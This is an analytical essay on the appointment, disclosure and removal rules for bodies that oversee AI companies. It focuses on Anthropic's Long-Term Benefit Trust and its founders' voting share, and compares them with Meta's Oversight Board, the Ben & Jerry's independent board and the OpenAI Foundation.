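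A minimum membership rule can do a lot of damage when seats are slow to fill. If Anthropic's Trust had needed four members to elect a director, it could not have elected Kreps, Hastings, Liddell or Narasimhan when it did. Such a freeze usually favours managers, who can keep running the company while their overseers cannot act. Anyone who wanted to disable the body would only have to delay an appointment. At the very least, the minimum should not apply to votes that fill the body's own vacancies, or a body that fell below it could never recover.

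A deadline presses the remaining members to fill a vacancy while leaving them able to act. Under a six-month deadline, the trustees would have had to fill Matheny's seat by June 2024, a year before Fontaine arrived. A deadline also makes a hurried choice more likely, and with annual terms the trustees could correct a bad one only after some months. Missing the deadline must also have a consequence, since the trustees could otherwise just keep looking.

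Someone else could end up making the appointment. Under Delaware law, when a director elected by one class of shares leaves a company's board, the remaining directors elected by that class can fill the seat unless the company's documents provide otherwise. Applied to Kreps's seat, this rule would have let Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan choose a fourth director while the trustees were busy. The trustees would have lost that choice, and the Trust's appointees would have started choosing one another.

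A default appointer gives anyone who expects to like its choice a reason to stall. If Anthropic's board could fill an overdue seat on the Trust, for example, a trustee sympathetic to management could block every candidate and wait for the board to choose. The default appointer should therefore be a body that neither side can count on for a favorable choice, such as a court or a scientific academy, provided it knows enough about AI to choose well.

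According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), if most of Anthropic's continuing co-founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes generally follow those of ordinary Class A shareholders. The founders have a good reason to compromise because they lose control of the decision if they fail to agree. A default appointor could put similar pressure on the trustees.

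Staggered terms, which end in different years, reduce the chance that several members leave at once. They might have prevented Bahl and Robinson from both leaving in January 2026. But Matheny, Christiano and Cuéllar left for other work, and members who want to resign can do so however long or well timed their terms are. Staggering also slows the removal of a member who performs badly.

A related rule would let members whose terms have expired stay until a successor takes office. Under such a rule, if Bahl or Robinson had been willing to stay, the Trust would have had four members when it elected Liddell and Narasimhan. The rule would be unsuitable for someone leaving because of a conflict, and a member could stay for years if the others never chose a replacement.

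The Trust would probably have benefited most from a deadline after which an outside appointer filled the vacancy, because that would have covered resignations as well as expired terms. The trustees could reduce the risk of a rushed appointment by keeping a short list of candidates they had already interviewed. They would need to update the list every year or so, because some candidates would take jobs that ruled them out.

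## Which appointment rules are public and which are not

Outsiders can complain about a missed deadline or a missing quorum only if they know the rule, and for most of the Trust's existence they did not. The agreement that governs Anthropic's trustees seems to have become public on 26 October 2026, five days after Stubbs joined. By then the Trust had appointed four trustees and at least four company directors under rules the public could not read.

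### Where to look for an appointment rule

The rules for appointing directors at a company like Anthropic are spread across several documents. The charter, which Delaware calls a certificate of incorporation, sets out which class of shares elects which directors. If a trust holds those shares, the trust agreement governs how the trustees decide. The trustees may also have signed a voting agreement, a contract in which shareholders promise to vote a certain way. Start-up founders and investors often use one to guarantee each other board seats. Bylaws cover practical matters, such as how much notice a meeting needs.

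| Document | What it can reveal about appointments | Who can read it at a private company | Who can read it after a US listing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charter | Which shares elect which directors, and who breaks ties | Anyone who orders a copy from the state | Anyone |
| Bylaws | Notice, quorum and how to fill vacancies | Directors and shareholders | Anyone |
| Trust agreement | How trustees join, stay and leave | The people who signed it | Anyone, if the company files it |
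| Voting agreement | Promises to vote for particular people | The people who signed it | Anyone, if it is still in force and important to investors |
| Prospectus | The company's summary of these rules | Nobody, because there isn't one | Anyone |

Strangers who deal with a company may need to check its charter, so the state keeps a copy. A trust is traditionally a private matter, often within a family. Anthropic's trust is a common law trust, and loops noted that it does not have to make any public filings. But a company that wants to sell shares to the public must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and attach its charter, bylaws and important contracts as exhibits.

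Most readers stop at the prospectus. Investors can sue over a materially false statement in it, so it is more dependable than a blog post, but it is still the company's own summary. On the cover, Anthropic wrote that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors". To learn what exceptions "generally" allows, a reader needs the longer governance section or, better, the agreement itself.

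Someone who reads only a company's charter can also miss voting arrangements. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable proxies among Anthropic's IPO exhibits. They let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities, though they make little difference to board elections while the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes.

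### Three years of partial disclosure

When Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023, it covered the choice of future trustees in one sentence. Morley and colleagues soon added that the trustees must consult the company. They also mentioned that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but did not say how large.

In 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* counted only three public sources on the Trust, two of them from the company and its lawyers. The post complained that Anthropic cited the Trust as a reason to believe the company would put safety ahead of profit, but had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

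Critics could get Anthropic's certificates of incorporation without the company's permission. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that tracked AI companies' safety practices, obtained them from the State of Delaware and shared them in an online folder. Willison (2026), a software developer, compared the versions in the folder and found that the company's purpose in 2021 was the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Anthropic later changed this to humanity's long-term benefit.

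The charter stated how many directors the Trust could elect but not how the trustees chose them. In the September 2026 version, loops found a clause that let the Trust enter into "the Voting Agreement", another unpublished document, without breaking the limits on transferring its share. The charter also used this agreement to define "Founders", which suggested that the agreement was already in force. On 7 October loops urged Anthropic to publish both agreements immediately, but thought that waiting a month or two for the stock market listing would not be so bad.

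Two weeks later The Wall Street Journal made a similar complaint to a much larger audience. Its article, which Bilanz carried in German, contrasted executives' enthusiasm about revenue and technology at an investor meeting with how little anyone knew about the Trust. It also said the Trust could block important decisions. But according to Popular AI, the filing published four days later said the trustees had no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Both accounts could be true if, for example, the Trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects. Still, three years after the Trust began, readers should not have had to guess what its basic powers were.

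By then the SEC had been looking at the company's plans for months. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). US rules allow this as long as the company files publicly at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, which gave outsiders 24 days to study the filing before trading began.

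### What the filing revealed and what it left out

Anthropic attached 33 exhibits. The last two on Rijo's list, numbered 99.1 and 99.2, are "the trust and founder agreements". These are very probably the agreement that governs the Trust and the agreement for the co-founders' company. If so, anyone can now download the Trust agreement, which critics had been requesting for more than two years.

The trust agreement is filed under exhibit number 99, which SEC rules use mainly for additional documents that a company wishes to file. The charter and important contracts have lower numbers and are compulsory. Anthropic may have included the trust agreement by choice, or because the SEC's staff asked for it. A listed company generally has to report a change to its charter or bylaws within four business days. It has no equally clear duty to report a change to a document it chose to add, so the public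 copy of the trust agreement could go out of date without outsiders noticing.

Rijo's list does not include a voting agreement. Such agreements usually end when a start-up goes public, so Anthropic's may have expired when the company did so. A stockholders' agreement is among the exhibits and may have replaced it. The omission may therefore not matter for future appointments. But the old agreement may well have been in force when the Trust elected its first four directors, and outsiders still cannot check whether it affected those choices.

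The list also has no separate entry for the agreement that lets trustees request information and resources from the company, though this may be part of the trust agreement. If it is not, outsiders cannot tell how easily Anthropic could refuse to pay for an independent search for trustees.

Companies can black out confidential parts of an exhibit that investors do not need. The redactions Rijo describes cover commercial terms, such as chip prices and the revenue targets attached to Google's funding, which have no obvious bearing on who becomes a trustee.

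Outsiders still know little about how the trustees use their rules. They do not know who suggested Stubbs, how many other people the trustees considered, whether all the trustees voted for him or whether Anthropic's executives objected to anyone. They also do not know whether the agreement had the same terms when the trustees made their earlier appointments, since the trustees could have amended it before the company filed it.

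### Who elected Chris Liddell?

When Liddell joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, the company's announcement left out who had elected him. loops worked it out by counting seats. Common shareholders had elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei. Holders of voting preferred shares, the kind that start-ups sell to investors, had elected Yasmin Razavi. The other four seats belonged to the Trust, so Liddell had to hold one of them.

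This was good reasoning, but it required a copy of the charter and an accurate list of the other directors. It would have given the wrong answer if Razavi had quietly resigned and the investors had chosen Liddell to replace her. It also shows only who had the legal right to elect him. If the voting agreement obliged the Trust to accept someone else's nominee, then someone else chose Liddell, even though the trustees elected him.

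People had reason to wonder who chose Liddell, because he had worked in the Trump White House. The trustees might have picked him themselves because they wanted a director with government experience. Executives might equally have suggested him to improve relations with the administration, and would then have helped choose one of their own supervisors. Naming the Trust in the announcement would not have ruled out the executives' involvement, but it would have made the trustees publicly responsible for the choice.

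Two months later Anthropic did name the Trust when it announced Narasimhan's appointment, and it did so again for Bernanke in July. The public can still get the wrong impression. Kahn opened his article on Stubbs by writing that "Anthropic has named" him to the Trust, and a casual reader would have concluded that the company had picked its own overseer.

Now that Anthropic is a listed company, a gap like the one in Liddell's announcement is less likely. When a director joins a listed company's board other than through a shareholder meeting, the company normally has four business days to report it and must describe any arrangement under which someone else selected the director. This rule does not cover trustees, who are not directors of the company, so Anthropic has no equally specific duty to announce a trustee's resignation.

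### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was more open about the rules for its Oversight Board. Anyone can read the board's charter, its bylaws and the agreement for the trust that funds it. The board reviews Meta's decisions to remove particular posts or leave them up, and Meta has promised to follow its rulings on those posts. It has no power over Meta's directors or executives, though, so less depends on its appointments than on those of Anthropic's Trust.

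The Oversight Board has published both the December 2025 version of the trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2026) and an earlier version with its amendments (Oversight Board, 2023). Many of the changes are routine, such as replacing Facebook's name with Meta's or deleting a clause and putting "[Intentionally Omitted]" in its place. Outsiders can compare the versions to see exactly what was removed, which they cannot do for Anthropic's trust agreement because the company published no earlier version.

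Under the board's charter, Facebook chose the first co-chairs and then worked with them to choose the other initial members. The trustees, whom Facebook had appointed, made the appointments official. The company announced the first 20 members in May 2020. For later vacancies, a committee of the board selects candidates and the trustees formally appoint them. Meta and members of the public can suggest names.

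The charter also put the likely size of a full board at 40 members. The board had only 23 in mid-2022, and anyone could compare the two numbers and ask why.

Publishing the rules did not settle doubts about the independence of Facebook's Oversight Board. In September 2020, before the board had decided any cases, a group of academics, journalists and campaigners launched a rival called the Real Facebook Oversight Board. Critics objected that Facebook had picked the official board's co-chairs, supplied its money and restricted what it could review. These facts were public and Facebook could hardly dispute them, so the argument was about whether the arrangement was good enough.

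Anthropic can probably expect something similar. Readers who are suspicious of the Trust because the company chose its first members will still be suspicious after reading the agreement, but they will be able to point to a clause, and Anthropic will have to defend or change it.

### Publishing the rule without publishing the discussion

Trustees have good reasons to discuss candidates in private. A referee who expects the candidate to read the reference will leave out any doubts. A senior official may refuse to be considered if a rejection would make the news. Privacy also makes lobbying harder, because outsiders do not know which trustees are undecided.

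There is some evidence that people speak less candidly when their discussions will be published. In 1993, members of the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates learned that the Fed had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage compared the discussions before and after this change and found that members voiced less disagreement once they knew the public would eventually read their words. Trustees who doubt a candidate the chief executive likes would have at least as much reason to keep quiet if their discussions were to be published.

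This is an argument for keeping discussions private, not for keeping the rule secret. Nobody is embarrassed if the public knows how many trustees must agree. A better argument for secrecy is that opponents could exploit the rule's weak points. If they learned that a body could not act with fewer than three members, they might offer one of the last three a job. But Anthropic's executives are in the best position to do that, and they already know the rules. Secrecy would mainly keep the information from people with less opportunity to misuse it, though a hostile government might be an exception.

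Keeping the rules private can also help while a design is new, because every published amendment attracts suspicion. Morley and colleagues called the Trust "a kind of modest experiment" in 2023, when it had not yet elected a director. That was a reasonable argument for delaying publication, but it was much weaker by April 2026, when the Trust's appointees held a majority on the board.

Publishing the rule lets lawyers and critics look for mistakes, such as an undefined duty to consult, before they matter. If the company and the trustees later disagree about whether an appointment was valid, the public can check the full text instead of relying on the extracts each side releases. Publication also helps people Anthropic has asked to trust the arrangement, including customers, employees and governments. Discussing OpenAI, Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker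 that outsiders struggle to judge a company's governance because companies do not have to disclose much.

The trustees could also publish a short record of each appointment without revealing what anyone said about the candidates. They could give the date the seat became vacant, the number of votes for and against, and whether anyone abstained because of a conflict of interest. They could confirm that they had consulted management but keep management's opinion private. The Federal Reserve already separates votes from discussion. It announces on the day of the decision how each member voted, but holds back the transcript. The trustees should probably leave out voters' names, because in a group of four a new colleague would otherwise learn who had voted against them.

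If an agreement really is too sensitive to publish, a company could let an independent lawyer read it in confidence and report any serious problems. This would have been a sensible compromise for the Trust before the listing, and it could still work for the old voting agreement. Readers would have to rely on the lawyer's judgment, so the report would be a poor substitute for the text, but better than guessing from stray references in a charter.

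Anthropic already has a suitable place to publish a record of appointments. Its 2026 Public Benefit Report, which it plans to repeat every year, includes a commentary by the Trust (Anthropic, 2026). Daniela Amodei wrote in the foreword that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work". In the next edition, the trustees could add a page on the year's vacancies and votes, and on any jobs the company offered them.

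## Removing overseers and overriding their appointing power

Good rules for appointing overseers do little if someone can easily undo the appointments. People who dislike an oversight body can defeat it by removing a member, letting a term lapse, changing who is eligible to serve, or rewriting or ending the body's powers.

Removal is the hardest method to hide, because someone has to decide to remove a specific person. Letting a term lapse is easier to hide, because whoever controls renewals can let it happen by doing nothing. At Anthropic, only the trustees seem to control renewals, so executives cannot force a trustee out by letting a one-year term lapse.

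A change to the eligibility rules can exclude or remove overseers while appearing routine. A rule that every trustee must have run a large organisation would sound sensible but exclude most AI safety researchers. A three-year limit on service, counting time already served, would immediately force out Neil Buddy Shah, the Trust's chair, without anyone having to accuse him of wrongdoing.

Who sits on an oversight body hardly matters if its powers are rewritten. Anthropic's trustees, for example, could keep their seats but lose the right to elect directors.

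### Changing the Trust without the trustees

Anthropic deliberately made this last kind of change possible. In 2023 Morley and colleagues described a single set of procedures for material changes to the Trust, covering the trust agreement, the company's charter and the main contracts between the two. A change needed the consent of one of these:

- the trustees and the stockholders
- the trustees and the company's directors, but only until the Trust could elect a majority of the directors
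- a supermajority of stockholders, without the trustees

The option of going through the directors should no longer be available, because the Trust can now elect four of the seven. There was good reason to remove it, since the trustees could otherwise have elected friendly directors and then agreed with them to enlarge the Trust's powers without asking any shareholder.

Morley and colleagues called the stockholder supermajority a "failsafe" that protects stockholders against the trustees' actions. It also gave Anthropic a way to fix an untried design. The required supermajority was to grow over time, as the company gained experience and as more powerful technology made a firm commitment more important. This would make early mistakes fairly easy to fix, while making the Trust hard to remove by the time the models were dangerous.

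This schedule works only if mistakes show up early. According to an automated fact-check on Longterm Wiki (2026), an online reference site, the general threshold rose from 75% to 85% of the relevant votes in November 2024. According to a second check on the site, the 75% rule ended a year later. Both are machine-written summaries, so the figures are approximate at best. On either date, the threshold rose before April 2026, when the Trust's appointees first held a majority on the board, so stockholders had seen very little of the Trust's work when the Trust became harder to undo.

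Changes could also be made without meeting the 75% rule, through a route that involved majorities of the founders' stock and of investors' preferred stock. After the rise, a separate 75% test applied to the founders' voting stock. The rules therefore seem to have given the founders' votes a special role well before the stock market listing.

The current threshold is unclear. Anthropic gives no percentage on the cover of its prospectus. In the September 2026 charter, loops found no way for shareholders to override the Trust without its consent. The charter let the Trust's share convert into ordinary stock only if the Trust and a supermajority of several share classes agreed. loops concluded that any procedure for dismantling the Trust must be in the trust agreement, so the place to look for the threshold is the copy that Anthropic has very probably now filed.

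### Is the Trust powerless?

The 2024 AI Lab Watch post that asked whether the Trust was powerless based much of its argument on the failsafe. If stockholders can end the Trust when it does something they dislike, the trustees may avoid doing such things. The stockholders would then never need to vote, and the Trust would appear to outsiders to get on well with everyone.

The post also pointed out that a supermajority offers little protection if a few investors own most of the shares. It suggested that Amazon and Google might be such investors. Anthropic could have answered this by publishing the percentages, and the post's author took the company's silence as a sign that the numbers would look bad.

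Some of this now looks too pessimistic. The Trust has elected at least four directors, and Amazon's and Google's shares carry no vote on general matters. If the 85% figure is right, holders of a little over 15% of the relevant votes could have blocked an attempt to end the Trust, which is a stronger safeguard than the post suggested. Secrecy was weak evidence about the contents, since companies keep many harmless agreements private.

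The post's main complaint still holds, because Anthropic has yet to show that the Trust can defy stockholders. The Trust chose a co-founder of Netflix and the chief executive of Novartis, and investors would probably have been happy to choose them too.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, view the failsafe more favourably. They call it a "kill switch" and think it may explain why Anthropic has avoided a crisis like OpenAI's in 2023. They argue that overseers whom nobody can replace may do too much and harm both investors and their own mission, in addition to critics' usual worry that self-appointed overseers will do too little. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that because of the switch he expects the trustees to back off if investors really dislike their plans.

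AI Lab Watch predicted the same behaviour and thought it was a defect, but whether it is one depends on the decision. If the trustees wanted Anthropic to take sides in a political dispute unrelated to AI, most people would be glad to see them back off. It would be a defect if they backed off from a long delay to a profitable model, because investors can be expected to dislike such a delay and Anthropic created the Trust for cases like that.

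### The founders' share

Anthropic's prospectus set out a new way of dividing shareholder votes. Just before selling shares to the public, the company was to issue a single Class F share to the Founder LLC, which belongs to seven of Anthropic's founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. Ben Mann is not among them, as Dina (2026) noted in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*. Anthropic said it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder", but he has no say over the share.

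Anthropic's Class F stock carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no right to profits. Issuing more stock does not dilute it. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They could give away 98% of their shares and still keep their say over the controlling vote, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

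Before the filing, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters story in Business Standard, reported that board elections would be a significant exception to the founders' control. The exception turned out to be narrower, covering only the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board. The founders' votes decide the election of the other three directors.

The founders therefore cannot outvote the Trust when it elects a director, but they might be able to on a proposal to change the Trust itself. Anthropic says Class F votes on "matters submitted to stockholders generally". Such a proposal could be one of those matters, or it could require separate votes by different classes of stock. If Class F votes count, outside shareholders cannot reach a supermajority without them, because all other votes total 49.9%. The founders would need some votes from other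 shareholders, and how many would depend on the threshold.

| Share of all votes required | Share of Class A votes the founders would need |
| --- | --- |
| Two-thirds | 33% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 85% | 70% |

Class A is the ordinary voting stock that the public can buy. The founders would start with some of these votes because they each own about 240 million Class A shares. By Lichtenberg's figures, the seven founders' Class A shares together make up around a tenth of the company.

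On this reading, the Class F share means that investors can use a protection meant for them only if the founders agree. That could help the Trust if its directors delayed a model and the founders supported the delay, because angry shareholders could not end the Trust. But if the founders opposed the delay, they would begin a campaign against the Trust with more than half of the votes. Two of the founders, the chief executive and the president, run the company that the Trust's directors supervise.

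A majority of the continuing founders, currently four people, decides how Class F votes. If only three founders remain, two will be enough, and those two could be the Amodei siblings. When the founders cannot agree, ordinary shareholders decide.

Class F ends if the Founder LLC has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The Trust can replace members who leave, but the founders' group can only shrink, so the departure of any five would end its power. Ordinary shareholders would presumably then elect the three directors the founders now choose, while the Trust would keep its four seats.

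Anthropic has also planned for the Trust losing its Class T share. KSL reports that if someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission obtained the share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This is a weak fallback. Anthropic added the Trust because it thought such provisions were not enough on their own.

### The employees' share

Anthropic's employees, apart from the co-founders, receive Class E stock, which carries no economic rights and lets them vote only on "certain limited matters". Popular AI describes these matters as "specified protections". In September, Business Standard had reported that the employees' votes would break ties on some corporate issues.

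Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. They would have to do so by changing or ending the Trust's rights, because Class F has no vote on the Trust's directors in an ordinary board election. This is plausible, since the older rules already gave the founders' stock a special role in such changes, and the Trust's powers are probably among the "protections" on which employees vote.

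But a vote on protections could also work as a veto. If ending the Trust requires the consent of the founders, the employees and most of the other shareholders, the founders and employees could not overrule the trustees on their own, and the employees could save the Trust by refusing. Mowshowitz may well be right, but his reading depends too much on the wording of the clause to be treated as settled.

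Either way, the employees could decide whether the Trust survives, so it matters how freely they would vote. They depend on Anthropic's executives for their jobs, and many own stock that could lose value if a model is delayed. Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* note that predicts that employees paid in equity will care more about profit than about a company's social mission. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, about 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave.

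Some of Anthropic's employees test its models and, unlike most shareholders, would know whether the trustees had a good reason to be worried. A secret ballot run by someone outside the company would make employees' votes more useful, because a safety researcher could then back the trustees without the chief executive finding out.

### Ben & Jerry's independent board

Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker, had a self-perpetuating board long before Anthropic existed. The consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and promised, in the merger agreement and related contracts, to preserve an independent board. Fried and Reiter describe a board of eleven seats. Unilever filled two of them, one with the chief executive it appointed. The other nine directors elected one another, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them.

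The Ben & Jerry's board looked after the company's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever controlled finance and operations. Unilever also promised not to prevent the board from doing its job, and the contracts let Ben & Jerry's ask a court to enforce that promise. On paper this was strong protection, because Unilever owned the whole company but could not choose most of its directors.

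For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. According to the board, the chief executive proposed closing a Vermont factory in 2008, and the board's objections persuaded Unilever not to close it.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories was inconsistent with its values. The board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, had made the decision over Unilever's objections. Unilever's chief executive at Ben & Jerry's added a sentence to the announcement promising to stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position.

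Several American states sold their Unilever investments, and Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value. The boycott announcement was not the only cause, since the company released disappointing results around the same time.

Unilever reversed the decision without removing any directors. In June 2022 it transferred the Israeli business and the rights to the Hebrew branding to the licensee, Avi Zinger, who could then sell the ice cream indefinitely. The directors kept their seats and formal powers, but Unilever no longer owned the business they had tried to control.

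An AI company might similarly move a model to another firm to get it away from an oversight body. loops reports that Anthropic must tell the Trust in advance about certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The Trust's directors would then have time to object, although advance notice alone would not stop the transfer.

The Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever in July 2022 for breaking the merger agreement, and later accused it of refusing to pay the independent directors. The parties settled in December 2022. In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement, blocked the board's public statements, and threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members personally. Unilever denied the claims.

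In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Before the separation was complete, the ice cream business said that Mittal no longer met the criteria for serving on the board, but she did not plan to resign. In mid-December Ben & Jerry's introduced a nine-year limit on directors' service, counting years already served. Mittal lost her seat under the limit, which also affected two other long-serving directors.

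The timing makes it hard to see the nine-year limit as routine, even though nine years is common for independent directors and a limit may benefit a board whose members choose one another. The contracts had left removal to the independent directors, but the new rules ended the chair's service without their votes. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem if others could set the trustees' eligibility rules. A trust agreement can prevent this by requiring the trustees' consent to such rules, or by applying new limits only to people appointed afterwards.

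Most members of Ben & Jerry's independent board left around the end of 2025. One legal proceeding between the directors and Unilever was still under way in May 2026. The departures could affect that dispute because the board had brought its lawsuits in Ben & Jerry's name, and a board with new members might be less interested in pursuing them.

### Who should have the last word?

Fried and Reiter think the Ben & Jerry's directors harmed Unilever's investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They interpret OpenAI's 2023 crisis similarly. (Fried gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper.) With an override, shareholders could stop trustees from persisting in a disastrous mistake. This matters for a body whose members choose their own successors, because every trustee might share the same mistaken view. Even AI Lab Watch accepted that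 some other group should perhaps be able to step in if the Trust collapsed or did something illegitimate.

But Ben & Jerry's is awkward evidence for a kill switch, because Unilever had none and still reversed the board's decision in eleven months. The contracts did make the reversal slower, more public and more expensive. A similar delay could be very useful to overseers trying to hold back a dangerous model, since it would give researchers time to test the model further and governments time to respond. A quick vote to end the Trust would remove that delay.

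An override is also less attractive when the people under supervision control most of the votes. Fried described Anthropic's override as a constraint that investors place on trustees, but he was speaking in June, before the company revealed the founders' new share. If that share counts in an override, the chief executive and his co-founders could lead a vote to end the body that elects most of his supervisors. Even if the founders are wise and sincere, and the trustees are sometimes wrong, the founders would be judging a dispute to which they were a party.

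Excluding the founders from the vote would not make it neutral, because the remaining investors also have money at stake. It would be better to require separate majorities of the founders, the employees and the outside shareholders. All three groups might still prefer profit to caution, but they would be less likely to agree to end the Trust over a single decision.

The drawback is that a bad trustee would be harder to remove. Courts can generally remove a trustee for a serious breach of duty without changing the trust's powers, though that would not help with a trustee who was honest but wrong.

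A delay would help with both problems. If a vote to end the Trust took effect only after six months, shareholders could still get rid of trustees who had stopped serving its purpose. In the meantime the Trust's directors would stay in office, and the founders could not use the vote to get a particular model released next week.

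## Appointment under an attorney general's conditions: the OpenAI Foundation

The directors of the OpenAI Foundation choose their own successors, much as Anthropic's trustees do, but two elected officials, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, can take them to court. In October 2025 both agreed not to oppose OpenAI's reorganisation in return for 20 concessions, several of which set rules for who may sit on which board. OpenAI made no promise about how the Foundation would choose its directors.

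### Why a charity has an outside supervisor

A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors, and nobody could list all the people OpenAI's nonprofit exists to benefit, so the attorney general acts for them. Delaware's attorney general represents "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California also supervises the Foundation because it operates and holds assets there. In the memorandum with OpenAI, the California Attorney General cites state law that gives the office the main responsibility for protecting charities' assets and making charities follow their founding documents.

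A purpose trust such as Anthropic's may have no supervisor like the attorney general. Suppose the trustees gave an empty seat to a close friend of the chief executive, who then helped elect directors who never delayed a model. The trust agreement lets Anthropic and its long-standing stockholders sue, but both might welcome the new trustee. If the Foundation's directors filled a seat this way, an attorney general with no stake in the company could demand documents and go to court. An attorney general might argue that a trust meant to benefit humanity is a charity, but nobody seems to have tried this with Anthropic.

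An attorney general supervises charities but does not choose their directors. To challenge an appointment, the attorney general would have to show that the sitting directors had breached a duty, for example by picking someone to please a business partner. Courts rarely overrule a board that made an honest choice, even a poor one.

### How the Foundation fills its own seats

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit filed with California's registry of charities, contains its bylaws from January 2016. Those bylaws make the directors the nonprofit's only members, and only members can elect or remove directors or amend the bylaws. The bylaws set no qualifications for directors.

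Directors served one-year terms, and their colleagues could remove them at any time without giving a reason. A majority of the directors in office made a quorum, and a majority of those present could elect a director. If these rules still applied to today's board of eleven, six directors could hold a meeting and four of them could elect a new director. A majority of the whole board could also remove a director by signing a written consent, without holding a meeting or warning the person concerned.

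OpenAI has changed at least part of its 2016 bylaws, which allowed no more than seven directors. A majority could still add or remove directors in 2023, but it is unclear how many of the other rules remain in force.

### Appointing and removing the company's directors

The rules for OpenAI Group, the commercial company, are much easier to find. The Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as it holds a special class of shares called Class N stock. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N stock or, with some exceptions for Class B stock, to create other shares that vote on directors. Investors therefore cannot weaken the Foundation's power by having the company issue them new voting shares without its approval.

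The Foundation can also remove any of these directors. Other shareholders need a two-thirds vote to remove one, which the Foundation's shares make difficult, as Not For Private Gain pointed out. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation used its 26% to oppose a removal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their votes, which they could not reach without Microsoft. New share issues could shrink the Foundation's stake and make removals easier, but the Foundation would still choose the replacements.

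The memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N stock. If the board did so, the Foundation would also lose its sole right of appointment.

Dismissing the company's chief executive may be harder than dismissing its directors. Drecksler (2026), in *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025*, summarised evidence from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to this second-hand account, the company's bylaws now require the votes of two-thirds of its non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive. There are eight, so Sam Altman would keep his job if three of them supported him. The Foundation could overcome this by replacing those three directors. If a simple majority of its board is enough, replacing them would take six of eleven votes, and two of the six could come from Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano,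 who have no vote on the company's board.

### Nine directors on both boards

As of early December 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. They are Bret Taylor (who chairs both boards), Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements, gives the same totals, which do not appear to have changed since.

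| Date | Foundation directors | Also on the company's board | On the Foundation's board only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 | Kolter |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | Kolter |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | Kolter and Christiano |

The overlap between the boards later shrank, but it first grew in July, when the OpenAI Foundation added Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Vince, who runs the financial services company BNY, to both. Taylor said their experience would be invaluable as OpenAI served more businesses and people, and the announcement also praised their philanthropy. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected the appointments with a possible stock market listing in 2027. According to Not For Private Gain, both companies are large enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website. The memorandum requires most of the company's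 directors to be independent, with no relationship that could compromise their judgment, but it lets the company's board decide who meets that test.

California and Delaware each required a second Foundation-only director within a year, but their wording differed slightly. Delaware required at least two Foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, who were not on the company's board. California's memorandum required "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. "Current" could mean in office in October 2025, which would require OpenAI to take an existing director off the company's board, or in office at the deadline, which would allow a newcomer. OpenAI seemed to adopt the first reading initially, since its website promised that a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation. It later appointed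 a newcomer, Christiano, and even its critics accept that this met the requirement.

The looser reading made little difference to the overlap between the boards. Moving an existing director would have left eight of ten directors on both boards, compared with nine of eleven now. But that director would have had to give up a vote at the company, and no one had to do so when Christiano was appointed instead.

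OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success moving together. This argument has some merit, since a director who attends the company's meetings will learn things that a separate board might never hear. The memorandum also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. On those issues, a person who sits on both boards should legally have the same duty on each.

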